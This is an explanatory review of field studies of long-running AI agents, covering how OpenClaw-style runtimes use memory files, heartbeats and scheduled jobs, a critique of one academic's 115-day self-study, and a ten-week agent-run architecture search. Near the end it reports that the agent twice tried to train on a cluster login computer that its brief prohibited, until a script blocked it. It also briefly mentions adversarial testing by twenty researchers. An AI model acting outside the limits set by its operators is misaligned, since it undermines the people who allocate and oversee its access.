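# Long-running autonomous AI agents in research and teaching: what field studies have reported

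## What is a long-running agent environment, and how is one studied?

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps files, instructions and tasks from one session to the next and can keep working between a person's messages. The agent environment includes the language model that produces the agent's text and selects its actions, the person who assigns the work, the files that serve as memory, the tools and accounts the agent can use, the scheduled jobs, and the rules about what needs permission. Field researchers study this whole environment over weeks or months, while benchmarks test only the model on short, fixed tasks. The researchers look at what people use the agent for, how much it does unprompted, how often someone has to correct it, and what it costs.

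The program that runs an agent is called its runtime. Several studies from 2026 used OpenClaw, an open-source runtime that people install on their own computer or a rented server. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Companies also offer related agents for shared use at work. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as examples. Such agents can work in a team's chats and documents, follow what the team is doing and carry out multi-step tasks in the background.

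### A day in an agent environment

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw and describes the traces it leaves on a disk. With this description, one can follow a message through the system, such as a researcher's Discord message telling her agent that a data file has a new version and that the tables in a manuscript must match it.

A module for Discord first converts the message into a common format. Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack have similar modules, so the rest of the system works the same way whichever of these apps is used. The message then goes to the gateway, the always-on process at the centre of OpenClaw. The gateway assigns it to a session, which is a continuing conversation with its own history.

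Next the gateway puts together the text that the model will read. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents run on isolated virtual machines, lists the files included on every turn: operating instructions, a persona, conventions for using tools, and a profile of the user. The gateway also adds long-term memory, the earlier conversation and the new message. Everything has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For the models that Wilson and colleagues used, the limit was between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (a token is a small unit of text, often a piece of a word).

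The model's output is either a reply or a request for a tool. Here the first request might be a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, that compares the old data file with the new one. The gateway runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A later request might start a script that recalculates the tables, and another might edit the manuscript. The loop continues until the model returns a reply with no tool request. An owner can set OpenClaw to hold risky commands until a person approves them. Without such limits, the agent can do whatever its account on the machine allows. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights.

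By the time the researcher reads a short answer in Discord, the agent has put the new tables in the manuscript file and added a line about the change of data to the day's notes. A separate transcript holds the messages, the tool calls and their results.

A busy session eventually fills the context window. The gateway then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the gateway runs a silent extra turn before compaction that prompts the agent to save important details to a memory file. A detail that is in neither the summary nor a memory file is no longer in the model's context, though it remains in the transcript. When the researcher starts a new session the next morning, the gateway loads the long-term memory file and the notes from that day and the day before.

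If the same job recurs with every data release, the agent or its owner can write the procedure down in a skill file, which *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) defines as a local instruction file for a reusable procedure. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw's skills may also contain scripts, which run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them.

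The researcher might also set up an agent role, such as a separately configured agent that only checks citations. Its instructions stay in their own folder after the task ends. OpenClaw can also start a subagent, a temporary helper that does one limited task under the main agent's authority. Extra agents cost money. In the system described in *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), each member of an agent team runs in its own session, so token use grows with the size of the team, and the developers leave simple work to a single agent.

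### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

The gateway also calls the model at regular intervals, even when nobody has sent a message. At each of these calls, known as heartbeats, the agent reads a checklist and acts only if something needs attention. In the design documented for earlier versions of OpenClaw, the default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour when the owner connected through certain Anthropic log-ins. Under the standard prompt, the agent was to follow its checklist file strictly and not revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discarded without showing the owner. If the checklist covered the inbox and an urgent email had arrived, the agent could send a message about it.

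A scheduled job, or cron job, starts a particular task at a time or interval chosen for that task, such as a briefing at seven every morning. The scheduler is part of the gateway, not the model. Jobs therefore survive a restart but start only while the gateway is running, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*.

The two mechanisms also differ in what the model can see. A heartbeat ran by default in the agent's main session, with the conversation in view, so a follow-up could refer to the data file that the researcher had mentioned that morning. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, a scheduled job could either go into the main session and wait for the next heartbeat or run in an isolated session of its own. Isolation keeps routine reports from cluttering the conversation, but the agent then has only the job's instructions and its files to work from. Nous Research's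 *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same distinction in Hermes, another runtime, where heartbeats share the current conversation and cron jobs get a fresh session each time.

Some scheduled jobs don't need a model. The scheduler in *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal agents, can send a prewritten reminder, run an ordinary script, start a full agent, or run a script and pass its output to an agent. The number of scheduled jobs is therefore a poor guide to how much work the model did on its own.

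Message counts can also be misleading, because OpenClaw sent the heartbeat prompt to the model as a user message. The transcript could keep this prompt even where the chat window hid it, so anyone counting "user messages" in such a log has to check how many a person wrote.

In 2026, OpenClaw first moved the heartbeat into the same scheduler as all other jobs, then retired the separate heartbeat mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how existing heartbeats become ordinary jobs that the owner can edit or delete. A new installation now starts with one job, called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default. The field studies from the first half of 2026 used the earlier design.

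### Why the memory is in files, and what rereading costs

A language model's weights are the numbers its developer set during training, and using the model does not change them. After a month of work with one researcher, her agent still runs on the same model as on the first day, which is also the model other customers use. Only the files that the runtime gives the model have changed. OpenClaw explains: "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk; there is no hidden state."

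Wang and colleagues sort these files into three groups. Skill files determine what the agent can do. Identity files hold its persona, its operating rules and a profile of its owner. Memory files hold what it has learned. The agent rewrites many of these files as it works, and the runtime loads them again later, so both good corrections and false notes can affect every later session. The owner can open the files, edit them or copy them to another machine. She can also replace the model and keep the memory, because the choice of model is a separate setting. In one part of their experiment, Wilson and colleagues changed only that setting.

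The model may not read every note that the agent stores. If the long-term memory file exceeds its size limit within the assembled text, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but loads a shortened copy. OpenClaw does not load older daily notes automatically, so the agent has to search for them.

Rereading also accounts for much of an agent's token use. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the runtime has to supply the whole text each time. Suppose the text is 50,000 tokens long and the model makes ten tool requests in a row, each adding 1,000 tokens. The runtime calls the model eleven times, with inputs totaling 605,000 tokens. About 90% of those, or 545,000, repeat material the model has already processed.

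Providers can store the processed form of the repeated part and charge less for using it again. Tokens read from this store are called cache reads, and tokens added to it are called cache writes. Two environments with the same token total can therefore cost very different amounts, so Alzahrani reports input, output, cache reads and cache writes separately and does not use their sum as a measure of cost.

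Frequent wake-ups multiply the effect of a long conversation history on token use. OpenClaw estimated that a heartbeat (a scheduled wake-up) uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At one every 30 minutes, day and night, the heartbeats alone would use about 4.8 million tokens a day with the full history, or 96,000 to 240,000 in fresh sessions.

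### Kinds of evidence

An agent environment records its own activity, such as messages, tool calls, scheduled runs and token counts. These records, called telemetry, are good for establishing when something happened and how often. They don't establish whether the work was good, so researchers either look for other evidence or use a proxy measure, something they can count that stands in for what they want to know.

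The fullest single account rests on self-observation. Alzahrani, an academic physician, analysed 115 days of logs and memory files from an environment that Alzahrani had also designed and used. An outsider would rarely get such access to private projects and daily corrections. Some of the measures are simple, such as the number of active days, meaning calendar days with at least one recoverable event from the main agent. Others are proxies, such as the estimate of output, for which Alzahrani counted dated memory notes recording that a manuscript, a piece of software or some other item was complete. Such a note may refer to a whole paper or to a small administrative document. The same person was user, designer, data source, analyst and beneficiary, there was no baseline period, and nobody systematically counted abandoned work. A study like this can document what one person built and how heavily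 that person used it, but it gives no estimate of what the same academic would have finished without the agent.

In a logged single run, researchers give an agent one long assignment and keep the complete record. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. The agent kept a research log as its memory, submitted one experiment at a time to a computer cluster and paused until it received a signal that the job had ended. The researchers also listed every human intervention, so a reader can see which decisions were the agent's. The main limitation they report is that they have only one run. Several parts of the workflow changed at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered, and a second run would have taken a different path because model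 output varies. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) fits this description less closely. It reports on a framework that its developers ran for more than 30 days on four research projects and evaluated by operational counts and costs rather than scores on fixed tasks.

Some studies use interviews to learn what logs don't record. Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, which a large technology company placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams over five months. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams. Their stated aim was to use the agent as a probe to bring out people's habits and expectations about teamwork, not to judge the product. They deliberately chose interviewees with favourable and unfavourable views. This is a sensible way to find the range of reactions, but the share of interviewees who held a view is then weak evidence of how common it was in the company. The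 agent's developers are among the paper's authors, although a separate group recruited the participants and analysed the interviews. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) also relies partly on interviews, of 30 to 90 minutes each, and covers more systems, across several organisations, with less detail on each.

A classroom study can add a controlled comparison. In *Out of sync* (2026), 48 students in 17 teams worked with a persistent agent in weekly sessions for five weeks. The researchers set the agent to challenge quick agreement in some teams and to draw in quieter members in others. Because they chose the agent's role, they can link it to the students' reactions more confidently than interviewers could, and the weekly measurements let them track changes over time. Comparing two agent roles does not show whether students do better with an agent than without one.

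Answering that would ideally take a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to one of two groups, with the agent or without it. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in skill and motivation, so the difference in their results is a fair estimate of the agent's average effect. Persistent agents are hard to study this way because their files become tailored to their owners over time. After two months, no two participants have quite the same agent, but a short trial would miss any effects that depend on accumulated memory.

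Experimenting on the agents themselves is easier. Wilson and colleagues placed 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for a week and varied their personality file, their model or their operating rules. They used one agent for each personality and each model, so a difference between two agents may partly reflect chance. Shapira and colleagues asked 20 researchers to try to break their agents. One successful attempt proves that a failure can happen, but such a test doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

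Platform traces are logs from the servers behind a large service, and they cover thousands of sessions that no researcher arranged. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) separates tasks started by a user from tasks started by an automatic trigger, which is the closest thing to a direct count of unprompted activity. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 24 hours in three deployed applications, one of them similar to OpenClaw. Engineers can work out timing and load from such data, but they learn little about whether anyone used the results, and a single day is too short to show how an environment develops over months.

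| Study | Setting | Length | Kind of evidence | Features described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani | One academic's research, teaching and software work | 115 days | Self-observation | Memory, schedule, shell, roles |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | Design of an image-recognition network | About 10 weeks | Logged single run | Memory, code editing and cluster jobs; restarts when a job ends; one agent |
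| *Deep Researcher Agent* | Four deep-learning projects | More than 30 days | Developers' deployment report | Persistent session, experiments on GPU servers; one agent per project |
| Qadri and colleagues | Over 20 teams in a technology company | 5 months | Team deployment with interviews | Memory for each team; unprompted action in chats and documents |
| *Measuring Agents in Production* | Agents in use at several organisations | 30–90 minutes per interview | Interviews | Reported only in aggregate |
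| *Out of sync* | University course, 17 student teams | 5 weeks | Classroom experiment | Persistent teammate; triggers for unprompted comments |
| Wilson and colleagues | 13 agents on a social network | 1 week | Field experiment on agents | Memory, schedule |
| Shapira and colleagues | Agents on isolated virtual machines, twenty testers | 2 weeks | Adversarial testing | Memory, schedule, shell |
| *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* | Agent platform | Weekdays and weekends | Platform trace | Automatic triggers, recurring tasks |
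| *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* | Three deployed applications | 24 hours | Platform trace | Sessions that users can resume after long pauses |

Few studies cover memory, scheduled work, shell access and separate agent roles together. Alzahrani's is the only one in the table that does, and it is also the only one in which a single person filled every human role. The classroom experiment has a stronger comparison but a much simpler agent, so its findings do not directly apply to an agent with shell access and its own schedule.

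## What did one academic's agent environment do in 115 days?

Alzahrani, a physician-scientist in Jeddah, ran a persistent agent on OpenClaw from 31 January to 25 May 2026 and sent it work through Discord. The work included research manuscripts, teaching guides, websites, LinkedIn posts and the rules for running the agent. Afterwards, Alzahrani reviewed the logs and memory files and counted their contents.

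### What was on the server

The environment ran on a rented server with four virtual processors and 7.8 GiB of memory, about what a cheap laptop has. That was enough because the language models ran on the providers' computers, while the server stored the files and ran OpenClaw's gateway. By the end, OpenClaw and its workspace took up 16 GB of disk space.

Alzahrani found 502 memory-related files, including 99 daily notes. Since OpenClaw loads few notes automatically, the model would have seen most of these files only when the agent searched for them. Alzahrani also counted 57 skill files, but warns that the count doesn't measure how often the agent followed them.

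The workspace had 17 agent directories, one for each agent role. The main agent had 4,309 of the 5,760 session files, or about three quarters. Alzahrani's usage figures cover only the 3,194 main-agent files that Alzahrani could parse, so they are closer to a minimum than to a full record.

The environment had a 5.4 GB backup from 5 May, with a checksum (a short code that shows whether a file has changed). Alzahrani could not confirm that any copy existed away from the server, or that anyone had tried restoring one. If the disk had failed, months of notes, corrections and procedures might have been lost, and the model provider has no copy of them.

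### Seven measures

Alzahrani proposes a framework for organising the results, PARE-M (Persistent Agentic Research Environment Measurement). It covers the environment's architecture, use, output, resources, reproducibility and governance. Governance here means the checks, corrections and rules that keep the agent's actions within bounds. Seven numbers summarise most of the results.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
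|---|---|---|
| Share of active days (ADF) | Days with at least one recoverable event ÷ days in the study | 96 ÷ 115 = 0.835 |
| Records (DRC) | Log records left after removing duplicates | 75,671 |
| Active system time | Sum of the gaps between events, with each gap counted as 30 minutes at most | 579.7 hours |
| Output rate (OPR) | Memory entries about finished work ÷ active days | 482 ÷ 96 = 5.02 |
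| Governance-event rate (GER) | Memory entries about failures, checks, corrections and rules ÷ active days | 889 ÷ 96 = 9.26 |
| Breadth (ASB) | Number of categories of files produced | 10 |
| Cache share (CDR) | Cache reads ÷ all recorded tokens, 1–25 May | 61.3 million ÷ 74.0 million = 0.829 |

The share of active days is the most reliable of these figures. If anything, it is slightly low, because the recoverable logs begin on 2 February. Over the 113 days the logs could cover, the share is 85%, so the agent was in regular use.

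The number of records is harder to interpret. OpenClaw can store the same event in several places, so Alzahrani removed copies by comparing identifiers or, for records without one, a fingerprint made from details such as the time, role, event type and beginning of the text. A single action can still leave two different records. When the agent runs a command, the conversation transcript gets a message with the result, and a separate log of each run, described in OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, can also record the call.

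That second log may explain why Alzahrani reports 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 tool calls, even though every result needs a call. The two numbers probably come from different logs, and the log with the calls probably covers only part of the period. If so, the tool results, about 194 per active day, are the better measure of how much the agent used its tools.

### How long was the agent active?

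The log recorded only when events happened, so Alzahrani calculated active time by putting the events in order and adding up the gaps between them, counting any gap longer than 30 minutes as 30. For events at times t₁, t₂ and so on, active time is the sum of min(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ, 30 minutes).

Suppose the log has events at 9:00, 9:10, 9:25, 13:00 and 13:05. The gaps are 10, 15, 215 and 5 minutes. With the 30-minute cap, the long gap counts as 30 minutes and the total is 60. With a 60-minute cap, the total is 90. In both cases, the three short gaps add up to 30 minutes, and the rest of the total is the capped value of the long gap.

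Alzahrani's total was 579.7 hours with the 30-minute cap and 674.1 hours with the 60-minute cap. Raising the cap adds nothing for gaps of up to 30 minutes and at most 30 minutes for each longer gap, so a difference of 94.4 hours means the log contains at least 189 gaps of more than half an hour. That is about two per active day, which a night's sleep and one long break would produce.

Each of those 189 gaps also added a full 30 minutes to the lower total, so at least 94 of the 579.7 hours (16%) are an allowance for pauses. At most about 485 hours came from events that followed each other within half an hour. That is at most about five hours a day over the 96 active days, compared with six in Alzahrani's main estimate.

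Neither number measures how long Alzahrani worked. If the agent runs a script for two hours and logs nothing in between, the method counts only 30 minutes, because it caps the gap between log entries. If Alzahrani reads a draft for 20 minutes between two messages, all 20 count, although the agent is idle. A job that runs unattended at three in the morning also counts. Alzahrani calls the result a proxy for system activity, not human labour time, and also reports estimates with caps of 15, 45 and 90 minutes.

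### Who sent the 8,059 "user" messages?

The main agent's logs contain 8,059 messages in the user role, or 84 per active day. Alzahrani's table lists them as human input events, but some may have been sent automatically. Heartbeat prompts and OpenClaw's automatic reminder to save memory before compaction can also appear in the logs as user messages. A scheduled job that runs in its own session also starts with a prompt written in advance.

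The active-time estimate limits how many of the user messages could have been heartbeats. At the default interval, regular heartbeats are at least 30 minutes apart, so each new one adds at least 30 minutes to the total with the 30-minute cap, whatever else happens in between. That total is 579.7 hours, which allows for at most about 1,160 regular heartbeats, or 14% of the user messages. A half-hourly heartbeat running day and night for 113 days would have sent about 5,400. The number could be higher than 1,160 if the owner set a shorter interval or if finished background tasks triggered extra heartbeats, which OpenClaw's documentation says can happen. But an ordinary half-hourly heartbeat can't have produced most of the messages.

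Scheduled jobs are harder to estimate because several can start within the same half-hour. Alzahrani lists them as part of the environment but doesn't report what share of the activity they caused. The 4,309 session files are weak evidence of that share. They amount to 37 a day, far more than one would expect from a person who opens a few conversations, and isolated jobs could explain some of them because each run creates a new session with its own transcript. But separate Discord channels also have separate sessions, and by default OpenClaw removes the sessions of isolated jobs after 24 hours, so a file count could miss most of those runs.

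Alzahrani may still be able to separate much of the scheduled work from the messages a person wrote by searching the surviving transcripts. OpenClaw puts a job's identifier and name at the start of each isolated job's prompt, and the standard heartbeat prompt always has the same wording. Knowing how much of the work was scheduled would be valuable in a study of a persistent agent, because scheduled work is one of the main things that distinguish such an agent from a chatbot with a good memory.

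The message counts show that the typical exchange was short. For each user message, there were on average 2.9 agent messages and 2.3 tool results, so the agent usually took two or three steps before returning to the user. The average can hide a few very long runs among many quick questions, and heartbeats with nothing to report lower it. Still, if Alzahrani sent most of the user messages, the agent was under close direction. Even after subtracting 1,160 heartbeats, about 72 messages remain per active day.

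### What did it produce?

Alzahrani's main estimate of output comes from the memory files, which contain 1,423 dated sections. A section could count as an output event if it recorded that a substantial piece of work had been completed, delivered, deployed, submitted or revised. The search used terms such as "drafted", "deployed", "submitted" and "build passed". The rules excluded discussion alone, repeated notes about the same item (unless the version was materially new) and automatically generated files. This left 482 events.

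Five finished things a day may be less work than it sounds, because the events vary greatly in size and a paper that goes through four substantial revisions can count four times. The agent also wrote some of the notes itself, so an agent that keeps detailed notes will appear more productive than one that does the same work but records less of it.

Besides manuscripts and teaching materials, Alzahrani's categories of output include policies, lessons and safety rules for the environment, some of which exist only because the agent does. A rule for how the agent should deploy a website safely may well be necessary, but writing it is as much upkeep for the agent as a product of it. Alzahrani doesn't report how many of the 482 events were of this kind.

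The files themselves provide a second inventory, in ten categories that Alzahrani calls artifact surfaces.

| Category | Files |
|---|---|
| Teaching materials | 1,488 |
| Source code of the Aqrab website | 119 |
| Target-trial benchmark (manuscript, data and software) | 80 |
| LinkedIn and other content drafts | 54 |
| Operations documents | 41 |
| Manuscripts | 39 |
| Panel app for a calibration study | 39 |
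| Scripts | 37 |
| Research files for the calibration study | 22 |
| Revenue tools | 14 |

Teaching accounts for 77% of these 1,933 files and manuscripts for 2%, but these shares don't show how the agent's time was divided. The teaching folders hold guides, visuals, slides and video scripts, and a single set of slides can consist of dozens of image files, while a manuscript that took three weeks may be one file. Alzahrani notes that the count may include such generated assets. The 39 manuscript files include drafts, reports and responses to reviewers, so 39 is not the number of papers.

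Alzahrani proposes grouping the files into units such as one guide, one deployed app or one version of a manuscript. In the published table, this grouped count is "pending audit" for all ten categories. We therefore know that the environment produced teaching materials, but not how many guides or courses they amount to. We also can't tell from the files alone whether students learned anything from them.

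Because of these problems, Alzahrani presents the breadth of the agent's work, rather than the file total, as the defensible finding. The agent worked on research, teaching, software, public content and administration. I think this is accurate as a description of the range.

The count of ten is less certain because it depends on how one divides the folders. Three of the categories (the website, the calibration research and the panel app) belong to Aqrab, a research-methodology project with which Alzahrani is associated. Counting them as one project would reduce the total to eight.

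### Checks, corrections and rules

The memory files also yielded 889 events that Alzahrani groups under governance. They fall into five proposed classes:

- Verification: a check before or after an action, such as testing a software build or looking up a paper's DOI (its permanent identifier).
- Correction: the repair of an error after someone noticed it, such as a wrong citation or a bug in a login page.
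- Protocol: a new lasting rule, such as a checklist to go through before the agent does anything visible to outsiders.
- Safety: a potentially harmful disclosure or action that someone prevented or corrected, for example in the handling of passwords.
- Failure: a completed action with a wrong or unwanted result, such as a message sent twice, a bad DOI or a broken deployment.

In a persistent environment these classes can feed into one another. If the agent sends a message twice, its owner can have it write a rule to check the outbox first, which the runtime can load in later sessions. Alzahrani argues that governance is therefore part of the agent's capability, because the same files hold the context of a task and the lessons from earlier mistakes. The argument has some force in academic medicine, where one workspace may hold unpublished projects, letters from collaborators, passwords and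 drafts of public claims.

The total of 889 is close to uninterpretable, though, because it counts both passed tests and accidents, such as an email that was sent twice. The main text nevertheless divides the total by 96 active days, and Alzahrani cites the resulting rate of 9.26 events per day as evidence for the principal finding. According to the supplement, however, the total "should not be used as a rate until classified." This is right, because nobody can tell how often the agent needed correcting until the events have been sorted.

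A note that an app passed its tests could also be counted twice, as finished work and as a governance event. The search terms for finished work include "verified", "build passed" and "smoke test" (a quick check that software runs at all), and the examples of governance events include build tests and smoke tests.

It would also be easier to judge how well the rules worked if readers knew how severe the failures were and whether they recurred. A duplicate message to a colleague matters less than a leaked password, and Alzahrani says that the failures still need grading. If the agent repeated a mistake after the rule against it was in place, the rule didn't work, but the current count doesn't separate new rules from repeated ones.

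### What the tokens cost

Alzahrani has detailed token records only for 1 to 25 May. They cover 627 "model-completed" events and 73,950,305 tokens, or about 118,000 tokens per event. An average of only 1,204 tokens per event were output. Nearly all the rest was text that the model read, most of which it had processed before.

The cache share of 82.9% is not rereading's share of the cost. Alzahrani reports which provider routes the agent used but not which models, so the table uses OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-5.5 as an illustration: $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. It treats cache writes as ordinary input.

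| Kind of token | Number | Share of tokens | Cost at these prices | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 61,278,669 | 82.9% | $31 | 27% |
| Other input | 10,697,394 | 14.5% | $53 | 47% |
| Output | 754,633 | 1.0% | $23 | 20% |
| Cache writes | 1,219,609 | 1.6% | $6 | 5% |

The total would be about $113, or about $389 without the discount for cached input. Output is 1% of the tokens but would cost about three quarters as much as all the cache reads.

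Alzahrani spent around $1,961 over the whole study, or roughly $510 a month. The figure comes from a cost summary in the agent's memory, which Alzahrani has not yet checked against invoices. The server bill and some billing records for other services were not available. The total can't be calculated from the May token counts, partly because the token records omit some usage and partly because many of the tokens may not have been priced individually. About 93% of the May tokens went through the OpenAI Codex route, which OpenClaw's setup guide describes as the way to use a ChatGPT subscription instead of an account billed by use. Under a flat subscription, additional tokens cost nothing extra until the user reaches a limit.

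For these reasons Alzahrani suggests measuring the cost per completed artifact, such as a guide, an app or an analysis. This is sensible because it shows users what they paid for a finished product, say $20 for a teaching guide, which a token count does not. It also includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of the artifacts that succeeded.

The data allow only a rough estimate of the cost per output. Recorded spending was $1,961 for 482 output events, so each event averaged about $4, along with 17 user messages and 72 minutes of active system time. Calling $4 the price of an artifact would be misleading, because an event may be anything from a manuscript to a repaired script. The figure also leaves out the most expensive part, the user's time. If Alzahrani wrote 6,900 of the messages and spent one minute on each, the messages alone would have taken 115 hours. At $50 an hour, that time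 would cost $5,750, almost three times the recorded spending.

Alzahrani also suggests two related measures, the cost per verified workflow and the cost per avoided correction. Verified workflows can be counted, but avoided corrections are mistakes that didn't happen, so estimating their number would require knowing how the agent performs without its rules.

### Did the agent expand what one academic could do?

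Alzahrani sums up the results as "capacity expansion, not proven labor substitution." Capacity expansion would mean the academic could do more, or more kinds of work, than before, whereas substitution would mean the agent took over work and the academic had to do less. Alzahrani found no sign of substitution in the totals, and explains that the range of delegated work grew as the environment gained memory, tools and procedures.

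The caution about labour is justified. The claim about capacity needs the same caution, because "more than before" requires a baseline and the study has none. Alzahrani supports the claim with five of the seven measures (the share of active days, the records, the output rate, the governance-event rate and the breadth), all of which describe the period with the agent. An academic who was already finishing five things a day in ten categories before using the agent would have produced the same values without any expansion in capacity.

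One could instead look for growth within the 115 days. Alzahrani plots the cumulative number of events, which can only go up, along with daily active time and daily counts of memory entries. A rise in the daily figures would be more informative, but it could have several causes. Alzahrani was learning to use the system, a deadline or a new course may have brought more work, and the agent may have started keeping better notes.

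Missing logs could also make use appear to have grown. OpenClaw's current documentation describes an automatic clean-up that removes old session entries, by default after 30 days. If something similar was running in early 2026, February would look quieter than it was. The wider logs contain 1,286 model-completed events for the whole period, and the stricter May subset contains 627. If those 627 are part of the 1,286, almost half of the events fall in the last 25 days. Use could have surged in May, or more of the earlier logs could have been lost.

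Alzahrani attributes the expansion to accumulated context and reusable procedures. The evidence is the 502 memory files, the 57 skill files and the high cache share. The file counts show what the agent had stored but not what it used. The cache share has a simpler explanation, which is that most of the input in any run with many tool requests is repeated, even in a new session with no memory files.

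Alzahrani also found that events with more cache reads tended to have more output (rank correlation 0.70), and takes this to mean that large outputs came from work with a lot of context. But if one logged event can cover several model calls, longer runs will have more of both, and the correlation would appear even if the stored context were useless.

The claim may still be true. Alzahrani used the agent for almost four months and paid for it, which people rarely do with a tool that gets in their way. Alzahrani, a physician, also produced a working website, a study app and a benchmark in that time, work that would plausibly have needed a programmer otherwise. But Alzahrani was studying the agent and had a professional interest in AI tools for research, so the steady use is weaker evidence than it would be from an ordinary user. There is also no record of projects that went nowhere, so the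 inventory doesn't show what share of projects were finished.

Alzahrani concedes nearly all of this in the limitations section. The study had no control group, baseline, list of planned outputs or independent coder, and Alzahrani concludes that causal claims about productivity would be inappropriate. Alzahrani argues that the case is still useful as a structured description of a system, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix reported software bugs, can't show what happens to a workspace over four months. That defence justifies the inventory, the active days and the account of how the environment was set up, but it doesn't justify the word "expansion".

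### How a follow-up could settle it

For the next version, Alzahrani plans to publish the rules for extracting events and a description of the data with private details removed. An independent auditor would check a sample of the governance events, and a separate list would cover attempted and abandoned work. The files still need grouping into real artifacts, and the spending needs checking against invoices. These steps would correct the counts; for instance, the 889 events would be reported as five numbers, including the number of failures.

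They would not supply a baseline, and after four months with the agent it is too late to collect one for this case. Alzahrani's efficiency hypothesis suggests a comparison that doesn't need one. It predicts that comparable work will take fewer prompts, fewer corrections, less active time or less money once the agent has built up memory and procedures. If the first five teaching guides took 40 messages each and the last five took 15, with no loss of quality, that would be much better evidence than any total, because the same person would be making the same kind of thing.

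Some doubt would remain even then, because Alzahrani would also have had practice and the models may have improved in the meantime. Alzahrani could address both problems by switching off the stored memory and skill files for a randomly chosen half of the guides, then having an independent reader grade all the guides without knowing which were which. This would be somewhat inconvenient for a few weeks, but it would test the accumulated files directly, and a single academic could do it.

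## How does an agent behave when it runs experiments for ten weeks?

Safdar and Saadeldin had one agent design an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. They recorded the failures too, whereas Alzahrani's records leave out the projects that went nowhere. Their table lists 111 proposed changes, each with its measured result and whether the agent kept it. The agent kept 35. It submitted about 150 jobs to a shared computer cluster and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that people train neural networks on.

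### The design problem

An image-recognition network turns a photo into a stack of maps called channels, each showing where a learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears. A standard vision transformer uses a step called attention to compare different places in the photo, so it can connect an ear in one corner with a tail in another. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed their network to use attention only to compare channels with each other, and it had to handle positions with small filters that process neighbouring pixels. The agent had to make such a network competitive with standard ones of a similar size.

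The researchers chose the problem partly because it was unfamiliar. Most published recipes for vision transformers concern spatial attention, so the agent couldn't copy one.

### One pass through the loop

For every experiment, the agent went through the same steps:

1. It read its research log, and later also a summary of the log.
2. It proposed one change to the current best design, known as the champion, and gave a reason.
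3. It edited the settings or the code and checked that the network stayed within the limits on size and computation.
4. It wrote the reason, the exact change and the expected cost in the log.
5. It submitted one training job and ended its turn.
6. When the job finished, a small script restarted the agent, which read the accuracy and added it to the log with a short interpretation.
7. If the accuracy beat the champion's, the agent saved the change and the new design became the champion. Otherwise it restored the old one.

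The agent wrote down its reasons before each job ran, so the log records what it thought before it knew the result. Ending its turn while it waited for a job saved tokens. The median job took two and a half hours and the longest took six days, and queues and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

Some of these rules came from early mistakes. The agent mistook queued jobs for running ones and twice tried to train a network on the cluster's login computer, which the brief prohibited. After that, a script blocked such attempts. Later the log grew too long for the agent to use well, so the researchers had it write the summary mentioned in step 1.

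### What ten weeks of experiments achieved

The run had three main phases, and the first had two parts. The researchers decided when each phase began. Accuracy is the share of held-out photos for which the network's first guess is right.

| Phase | Photos | Network size (parameters) | Proposals kept | Accuracy at start | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.8 million | 15 of 42 (36%) | 69.67% | 95.10% |
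| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 5.8 million | 8 of 21 (38%) | 95.10% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 22 million | 10 of 31 (32%) | 81.34% | 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 22 million | 2 of 17 (12%) | 77.65% | 77.91% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 26.92 points, and the agent's first proposal supplied 21.41 of them, or 79.5%. It added a feed-forward layer, a standard part of transformers, to the attention blocks. Safdar and Saadeldin classify this as a configuration change, so the code for the layer already existed and the agent only had to switch it on. The starting network was also small, with 1.72 million parameters compared with 5.99 million for the best Phase 1 design. The gain was therefore due more to the weak starting point than to the agent's inventiveness.

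Progress soon levelled off. The agent kept four of its first six proposals and five of the next seven, but only six of the 29 after that. Those six added 0.99 points in total, 0.68 of which came from a single change, turning off two techniques that blend training photos together.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because training the same network twice rarely gives exactly the same accuracy, and the researchers did not repeat every successful experiment to measure the variation. Nine of the 35 changes that the agent kept raised accuracy by 0.05 percentage points or less. If the researchers used CIFAR's usual 10,000 test photos, that is at most five more photos classified correctly. The agent was also inconsistent about small gains, keeping some of 0.01 points and discarding another.

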